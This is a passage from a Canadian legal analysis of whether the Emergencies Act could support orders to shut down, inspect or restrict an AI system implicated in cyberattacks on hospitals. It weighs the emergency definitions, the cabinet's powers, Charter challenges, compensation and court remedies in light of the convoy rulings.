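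A public order emergency must arise from "threats to the security of Canada". The serious violence part of that definition is hard to use here, because the convoy ruling did not count merely disabling infrastructure as serious violence. Harm to patients would be a better argument. In deciding what counts as serious violence, the Federal Court of Appeal relied partly on the Criminal Code's definition of terrorist activity, which includes causing "a serious risk to the health or safety of the public". Crashing a hospital's systems could create that risk even if no one touched a patient. But the serious violence must also have a political, religious or ideological objective, and a gang that wants a ransom has none.

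Sabotage needs no such objective. It only has to be against Canada or "detrimental to the interests of Canada". The convoy judges had no reason to define sabotage, so a court would probably look again to the Criminal Code, which has had a specific offence of sabotaging essential infrastructure since 2024. Deliberately disabling hospitals fits the ordinary meaning of sabotage, but a malfunction does not, because the word implies that somebody intended the damage. The government might argue that the AI system intended it, but Canadian law attributes intentions to people and companies, and a judge would be reluctant to extend that to software. If a foreign intelligence service was behind the attacks, the government could also rely on the part of the definition about clandestine foreign-influenced activity.

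By blaming criminals, the provider therefore undermines the case for a public welfare emergency but strengthens the case for a public order emergency. Its better argument is that the criminals are not using its computers. That would make an order against the provider pointless, although it would not disprove the emergency.

An international emergency involves "Canada and one or more other countries" and arises from "acts of intimidation or coercion" or from the real or imminent use of serious force or violence. Wark suggests that intimidation or coercion could now include cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition seems to cover a threat aimed at Canada alone, because the attacking country could be the other country involved, though Wark worries that it may not. He is more persuasive when he complains that the Act never defines intimidation or coercion, so a government would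 have to interpret the words creatively, as it did with the public order provisions in 2022. A threat from an ordinary criminal gang would fit the definition poorly unless a foreign state was directing the gang.

A war emergency requires an armed conflict, under way or about to begin, that involves Canada or an ally. A cyberattack alone would be a doubtful example. The government would have a much easier case if the cyberattack accompanied a missile attack on an ally.

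### Which powers support which order

After a valid proclamation, the cabinet still needs a power that covers the order it wants to make. These powers are in section 8 for a public welfare emergency, section 19 for a public order emergency, section 30 for an international emergency and section 40 for a war emergency.

| Emergency and first period | Shutdown order | Access order | Restriction order |
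|---|---|---|---|
| Public welfare, 90 days | "Requisition, use or disposition of property", applied to the servers | The same power, if weights and logs are property | Regulating the "distribution and availability" of essential services |
| Public order, 30 days | Prohibiting "the use of specified property" | Doubtful, with no general power to requisition or search | Regulating "the use of specified property" |
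| International, 60 days | Control of a "specified industry or service" | Appropriation, control or use of "property or services" | Control of a specified service, but not in order to control information |
| War, 120 days | Any order "necessary or advisable" | The same | The same |

If the attacks were sabotage, the cabinet would have a plausible power to shut the system down or restrict it, since servers are property and an order can specify them. It would have more trouble with the access order. Section 19 lets it direct people to "render essential services" for reasonable compensation, which might cover engineers helping a hospital block the attacks, but handing over a copy of the weights is not obviously a service.

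The government would cite the 2022 Economic Order, which made banks disclose records under the same section, but that order is a weak precedent. The Federal Court of Appeal pointed to the paragraph on penalties when it discussed the order's legal source. That paragraph lets the cabinet punish disobedience, but it leaves the source of a duty to disclose unexplained. A provider could argue that section 19 contains no such duty.

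In a public welfare emergency, the government could requisition the servers and whatever was on them. The restriction order might be awkward to defend, because to regulate who can use the system, the government would have to show that the system was an essential service or resource while also saying that most people could do without it.

Section 30 gives the cabinet broader powers in an international emergency, but the cabinet may not use them to censor, suppress or control "the publication or communication of any information". An order to stop the system sending commands to hospital computers would have a different purpose, even if it also silenced the chatbot. An order to stop the chatbot explaining how hospital networks work would be much harder to defend, because its purpose would be to control information. The cabinet might therefore have the power to switch the system off but not to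 censor its answers, even though censoring them would leave users with more of the service.

Geography could also limit the orders. In a public welfare or public order emergency, the cabinet can use its powers only in the areas the proclamation covers. The convoy judges suggested limiting the 2022 Regulations to the provinces with the most active protests. If the attacks had affected only Ontario's hospitals, a proclamation limited to Ontario would not reach data centres in Quebec. That problem doesn't arise here because the payment failures affect the whole country.

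The fines would do little to deter a large company, since the most the cabinet can set for disobeying an order is $5,000. It can also provide for up to five years in prison, which would concern the company's executives. In practice, the government might rely more on sending police to the data centre to enforce the order.

### Would it be a national emergency?

Every kind of emergency must meet the test in section 3. The attacks on hospitals are urgent and critical, and they endanger lives if surgeons have to cancel operations or ambulances have to go elsewhere. The government would need records of such harm, which it lacked in 2022. Payment failures alone would be a weaker basis, because the appeal court was not persuaded that disrupted trade had endangered anyone's health.

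The condition about the provinces is more difficult. Quebec might be able to close the data centres under its own emergency law. If it could but chose not to, the situation would not exceed its capacity, because the Federal Court of Appeal distinguished capacity from willingness. Ontario could not order the closure, but the court also rejected the idea that a crisis meets the test simply because it crosses a provincial border. Patients in Ontario might therefore depend on Quebec's decision.

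The government could answer in two ways. It could argue that no province has the authority to protect the payment system, because banking and telecommunications are federal matters. It could also rely on the other branch of section 3, which covers serious threats to its ability to preserve the country's "sovereignty, security and territorial integrity" and has no condition about the provinces. A provider might argue that the word "and" requires a threat to all three, which would be a very demanding test. The convoy judges did not have to consider this reading, because nobody claimed that the protests had met this branch.

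The cabinet must also have grounds to think that other federal laws are inadequate. Police could get a warrant to seize the servers and a court order for the logs. The telecommunications powers that Parliament passed in June 2026 might let a minister have the data centres disconnected, but only to protect the telecommunications system. The Attorney General could also ask a judge for an injunction against the provider. The government would find it hard to dismiss an injunction as inadequate, because judges can grant urgent ones within hours and could hear the provider's side before the system was shut down. Ministers would need a specific reason for not seeking one, such as evidence that warning the provider would also warn the attackers.

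Finally, the situation must be "of a temporary nature". The attacks probably are, since engineers can repair the networks and block the attackers. But the model's ability to help with such attacks will last as long as anyone has the weights. When Bud Bradley explained the definition to the House of Commons in 1988, he spoke of "the temporary character of the abnormal situation", which suggests Parliament was thinking of a crisis that would pass.

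A situation can be temporary without having a known end date. The Act's list includes drought and disease, which can last for years. The cabinet can also renew a public order emergency every 30 days, with no limit on the number of renewals, if it believes on reasonable grounds that the emergency will continue. A court might well accept two or three renewals while Parliament debated a permanent law. By the tenth, the provider could argue that the cabinet was using the Act to avoid passing a permanent law.

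The Constitution is another reason for caution. The Federal Court of Appeal quoted Justice Jean Beetz's 1976 description of the federal emergency power as "a temporary pro tanto amendment of a federal constitution", meaning that it changes the division of powers only as far as the emergency requires. Using the power against a permanent danger would make that change permanent, so the Act is a reasonable way to stop an attack under way but a poor way to regulate dangerous AI systems in general.

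### Strong reasons and weak reasons

A judge would read the cabinet's explanation to Parliament and ask whether it justified the proclamation. Two invented examples show how much the ruling could depend on that explanation.

In the strong one, the cabinet relies on a written assessment that Canada's electronic intelligence agency finished the night before. Analysts compared commands found in three hospitals with records of the provider's traffic, and the times and text matched. When the provider suspended forty accounts for an hour, the attacks stopped. The explanation covers the provider's theory about a stolen copy, why the analysts doubt it, Quebec's position, and why warrants, an injunction and orders to phone companies would not work in time.

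In the weak version, the cabinet writes that the system "may be contributing" to the attacks and cites unnamed foreign partners. Most of the document is about lost sales. The agency has told ministers that it does not yet know where the attacks come from. An official has promised a second assessment, but nobody writes it. The explanation mentions neither the provider's theory nor any alternative to emergency powers.

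A judge should uphold the strong version even if she finds the provider's theory slightly more convincing, because choosing between two well-supported views is the cabinet's job. The weak version would probably fail. The Federal Court of Appeal gave little weight to "unsubstantiated and vague reports from unidentified sources" in the 2022 explanation, and criticised the cabinet for going ahead without the further assessment that officials had requested.

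The result is harder to predict when the government has done only part of the work. If the agency doubts that the provider's system is responsible but the police think it is, the cabinet may follow the police, but it would have to explain why, because the agency's expertise would carry substantial weight. If the experts simply disagree and the cabinet explains its choice, the court should defer. If the technical evidence is excellent but nobody considered whether other laws could deal with the situation, the proclamation is at serious risk of being found unlawful, because the last-resort condition is part of the definition of a national emergency and government lawyers could not fix that omission in court.

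The judge would also review each order separately, because the cabinet must have reasonable grounds to believe that each one is necessary. The forty suspended accounts help to prove that the attacks came through the provider's system, but they also suggest that suspending accounts works, which weakens the case for shutting everything down. If it had evidence, the government could answer that the attackers opened new accounts by the next morning.

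If a foreign police force found the stolen copy on a server abroad in the third week, the original decision might still be reasonable, because ministers could not have known about it at the time. But they would have to consider the discovery before renewing the proclamation, and revoke any order that was no longer necessary.

### The Charter claims against each order

The provider could claim freedom of expression for its system's answers and privacy for its confidential material, but either claim could fail. Its users have stronger claims to freedom of expression, and the people whose information appears in the logs have a strong privacy claim.

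**The shutdown order** would stop a student from drafting a speech as well as a criminal from attacking a hospital. Much like the person holding a placard on Parliament Hill in 2022, the student would lose a means of expression because of what someone else is doing. The government would have to justify the order under section 1, and would easily show that protecting hospitals is a pressing and substantial objective.

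The disputed evidence matters more at the next step. If the attackers are using a stolen copy, as the provider claims, switching off the original would not help the hospitals, and the order might have no rational connection to its objective. Under the Supreme Court's ruling on Newfoundland and Labrador's travel ban, the government could act before it was certain, but it would still need evidence that the provider's system was involved.

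Minimal impairment would then depend on which functions engineers could turn off separately. If they could stop the system from running code and connecting to other computers while leaving ordinary conversation available, a complete shutdown would be hard to defend for long. If they needed two days to separate those functions, the government could probably justify a complete shutdown for that time.

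**The access order** combines very different demands. Government engineers may need the weights to find out what the model can do. A court might treat that access as a regulatory inspection, which needs fewer safeguards than a criminal search. The order would be easier to defend if the engineers had to test the model at the provider's office and could not take a copy away.

An order for every user's logs is harder to justify because it would repeat most of the faults of the 2022 bank reporting scheme. The Federal Court of Appeal treated bank records as part of the "biographical core of personal information" that people want to keep from the state. Conversations with a chatbot can be far more revealing, since people ask about their illnesses, marriages and legal problems.

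After the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge in February 2026, critics believed that OpenAI should have told police about the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, and there were proposals to regulate or nationalise AI. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (2026), a legal advocacy group in Calgary, warned that these proposals could bring Canadians' private conversations with AI systems under state surveillance. That risk is real if an order covers all the logs, but much smaller if it covers only the forty suspended accounts.

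A defensible order would cover only accounts with a documented link to the attacks. It would require a judge's approval or, if there was no time for that, a prompt check by someone neutral. It would also bar police from using the logs to prosecute people for other offences without a court's permission, and require that users be told afterwards so that they could object. This should not take long to draft, because the appeal court has already listed what the 2022 measures lacked.

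**The restriction order** would probably be the easiest to justify, since hospitals, universities and businesses could keep using the system. But its justification would depend on how the government chose the approved users. The government would have a good argument if it approved users based on proof of identity and account security. If it approved newspapers one by one, a journalist who was left out could claim that the government was choosing who may speak. An order that admitted only Canadian citizens, sorting users by nationality as the American order of June 2026 did, would also invite an equality claim under section 15 of the Charter.

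The list would also need clear criteria and a quick way to appeal. A provider told to admit only "trustworthy" users would have to guess who qualified, as the banks did in 2022.

The order that is easiest to justify under the Charter may not be the easiest to authorize under the Emergencies Act. In a public order emergency, for example, a government might be able to defend a supervised inspection of the weights under section 8 of the Charter but lack the power to order one under section 19 of the Act.

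### Why the cabinet cannot use section 33

Section 33 of the Charter would let the government avoid some of these claims, but the cabinet cannot use it alone. Only Parliament or a provincial legislature can declare, in a statute, that a law will operate despite section 2 or sections 7 to 15, which cover expression, privacy and equality. The declaration lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it.

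An emergency order is not an Act of Parliament, so a declaration in the order that it overrides the Charter would have no effect. The cabinet also cannot use an order to add such a declaration to the Emergencies Act, because section 4 prevents it from altering the Act.

A government with enough votes could ask Parliament to pass a short bill during the emergency, authorising the access order and declaring under section 33 of the Charter that the bill operates despite section 8. Both Houses would have to agree, in public. In *Ford v. Quebec* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a declaration cannot apply retroactively, so the bill would not protect searches already carried out. The declaration alone would also not validate a proclamation that was outside the Emergencies Act, because section 33 deals with rights, not with whether the cabinet met the Act's conditions.

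### Compensation, and who could sue

Compensation under the Emergencies Act also covers losses from things "purported to be done" under it, so a provider could claim even if the order turned out to be unlawful. The hospital that had to hire extra staff when it lost the system could claim too.

Claimants may receive less than they expect, because the cabinet can make regulations that set criteria and a maximum payment. A claimant who thinks the minister has offered too little has three months to appeal to an assessor, who is a Federal Court judge and can award more than the maximum. The provider would also have to show that the order caused its losses, so it could not claim for customers who left because of the attacks.

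To receive compensation, the Act requires the provider to give up "any right of action" against the Crown. It is unclear whether this would stop the provider from asking a court to declare the order unlawful, or only from suing for damages. A small provider that needed the money might sign anyway, and the challenger most directly affected by the order would then have much less reason to continue the case. Ministers and officials who act in good faith are not personally liable, but the Crown can be.

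The provider could clearly challenge all three orders, because each would impose a duty on it. A user who lost access would have a good claim to be directly affected, as the two men with frozen accounts were in 2022. People whose conversations were in the logs might never learn that the government had them, which is another reason to require notice. A civil liberties organisation could ask for public interest standing on their behalf, which would matter if the provider preferred to negotiate, as Anthropic did over the June 2026 order.

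Quebec could probably bring its own case if it thought the federal government had taken over a matter Quebec could handle itself. It could then raise the division of powers directly, unlike the provinces that only intervened in the convoy litigation.

### What a court could still do

The 2022 measures lasted nine days. The Federal Court (2024) ruled on 23 January 2024, almost two years after the proclamation, and the appeal court ruled on 16 January 2026, almost four years after it. The government had asked the Federal Court in May 2022 to strike out all four challenges (Attorney General of Canada, *AGC Factum on Motion to Strike*, 2022), but Justice Mosley dealt with that request only when he decided the cases.

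A stay is the fastest remedy. The Federal Court heard Kristen Nagle's 2022 request for one a week after she filed it, which would be fast enough for a 30-day emergency. However, the court warned that judges suspend duly enacted laws only in "the clearest of cases" (Federal Court, 2022). A provider would have better evidence of harm than Nagle did, but it would be asking a judge to restart a system that the government blamed for attacks on hospitals.

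The access order would give the provider its best argument for a stay. A provider can restart a system after a shutdown, though some customers may have left, and a restriction order is even easier to reverse. But once officials have copied the weights and read the logs, a judge cannot make them forget what they learned, even if she orders them to delete the copies and not use the information. A stay exists to prevent this kind of irreparable harm. A judge might let the government copy the material but keep it sealed until a full hearing a week or two later. If the attacks were continuing and engineers needed the logs that night, even a short wait might be too long.

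If the order is still in force at the full hearing, the court can quash all or part of it. For example, it might set aside the demand for every user's logs and leave the rest of the access order in force. If the emergency is over, the court can still declare that the proclamation was unlawful or that an order breached the Charter, as the judges did in the convoy case. A declaration would not give the provider back the year it lost, but it would help anyone the government was still prosecuting under the order and would bind lower courts in later cases.

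Damages are possible but uncertain. In *Vancouver v. Ward* (2010), the Supreme Court allowed damages for a Charter breach if they would compensate the victim, vindicate the right or deter future breaches. But in *Canada v. Power* (2024), it held that the state pays damages for passing a law that breaches the Charter only if the law was clearly unconstitutional or the state acted in bad faith or abused its power. A court might apply the same limit to an emergency regulation. If the Supreme Court upholds the ruling on bank records, a government that later took every user's logs without safeguards would find it harder to claim it had not known the law.

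### Does review restrain a government in advance?

The best argument that court review makes a difference is that it can change what officials do before anyone sues. Officials now know that a judge may read their threat assessment, their advice to the prime minister and their answers to the premiers. A lawyer drafting the access order can work from the appeal court's list of missing safeguards. Ministers who want a shutdown have a reason to ask for a written expert assessment first, and that assessment may lead them to choose something narrower.

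Wark expects future governments to be "extremely leery" of using the Act. Kent Roach, a national security law scholar, told him in an interview that this reluctance is "not always a bad thing". A provider could benefit from it without going to court, because officials would have more reason to take the provider's technical objections seriously.

But the prospect of review does not stop a determined government. In 2022 the prime minister went ahead despite the acting Clerk's warning about a legal challenge, and he had left office by the time the appeal court ruled. Nagle's lawyers argued that her lawsuit had led the government to end the emergency, but the Federal Court found no evidence of that.

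The argument that court review comes too late is stronger for AI than it was for the convoy. A protester whose bank froze his account got his money back within days. A provider whose system was offline for three months could lose its customers to a newer model, and four years would cover several generations of models. The government would also still have whatever it had copied. If ministers mainly want the weights or the logs, the prospect of a court declaring the order unlawful in 2031 may not deter them much.

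Parliament can act sooner than a court. In 2022 the House of Commons voted on the proclamation four days before the date set for the stay hearing, and a vote against it would have ended every order immediately. But the House can defeat a proclamation only if the government lacks a majority or loses the support of its own members. Even then, members would be voting on evidence that ministers had chosen to show them.

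Reluctance to use emergency powers can also do harm. Wark worries that the convoy rulings have "cast a pall" over the whole Act, including the parts that a government might need against a hostile state. If ministers spend three days perfecting their reasons while hospitals are offline, the order may survive in court, but patients may be harmed. The safest preparation is to do much of the legal work before a crisis, by deciding which agency will assess an AI incident, which systems can be partly disabled and what a lawful demand for logs would look like. The cabinet could then write a much better explanation in a day than it did in 2022.
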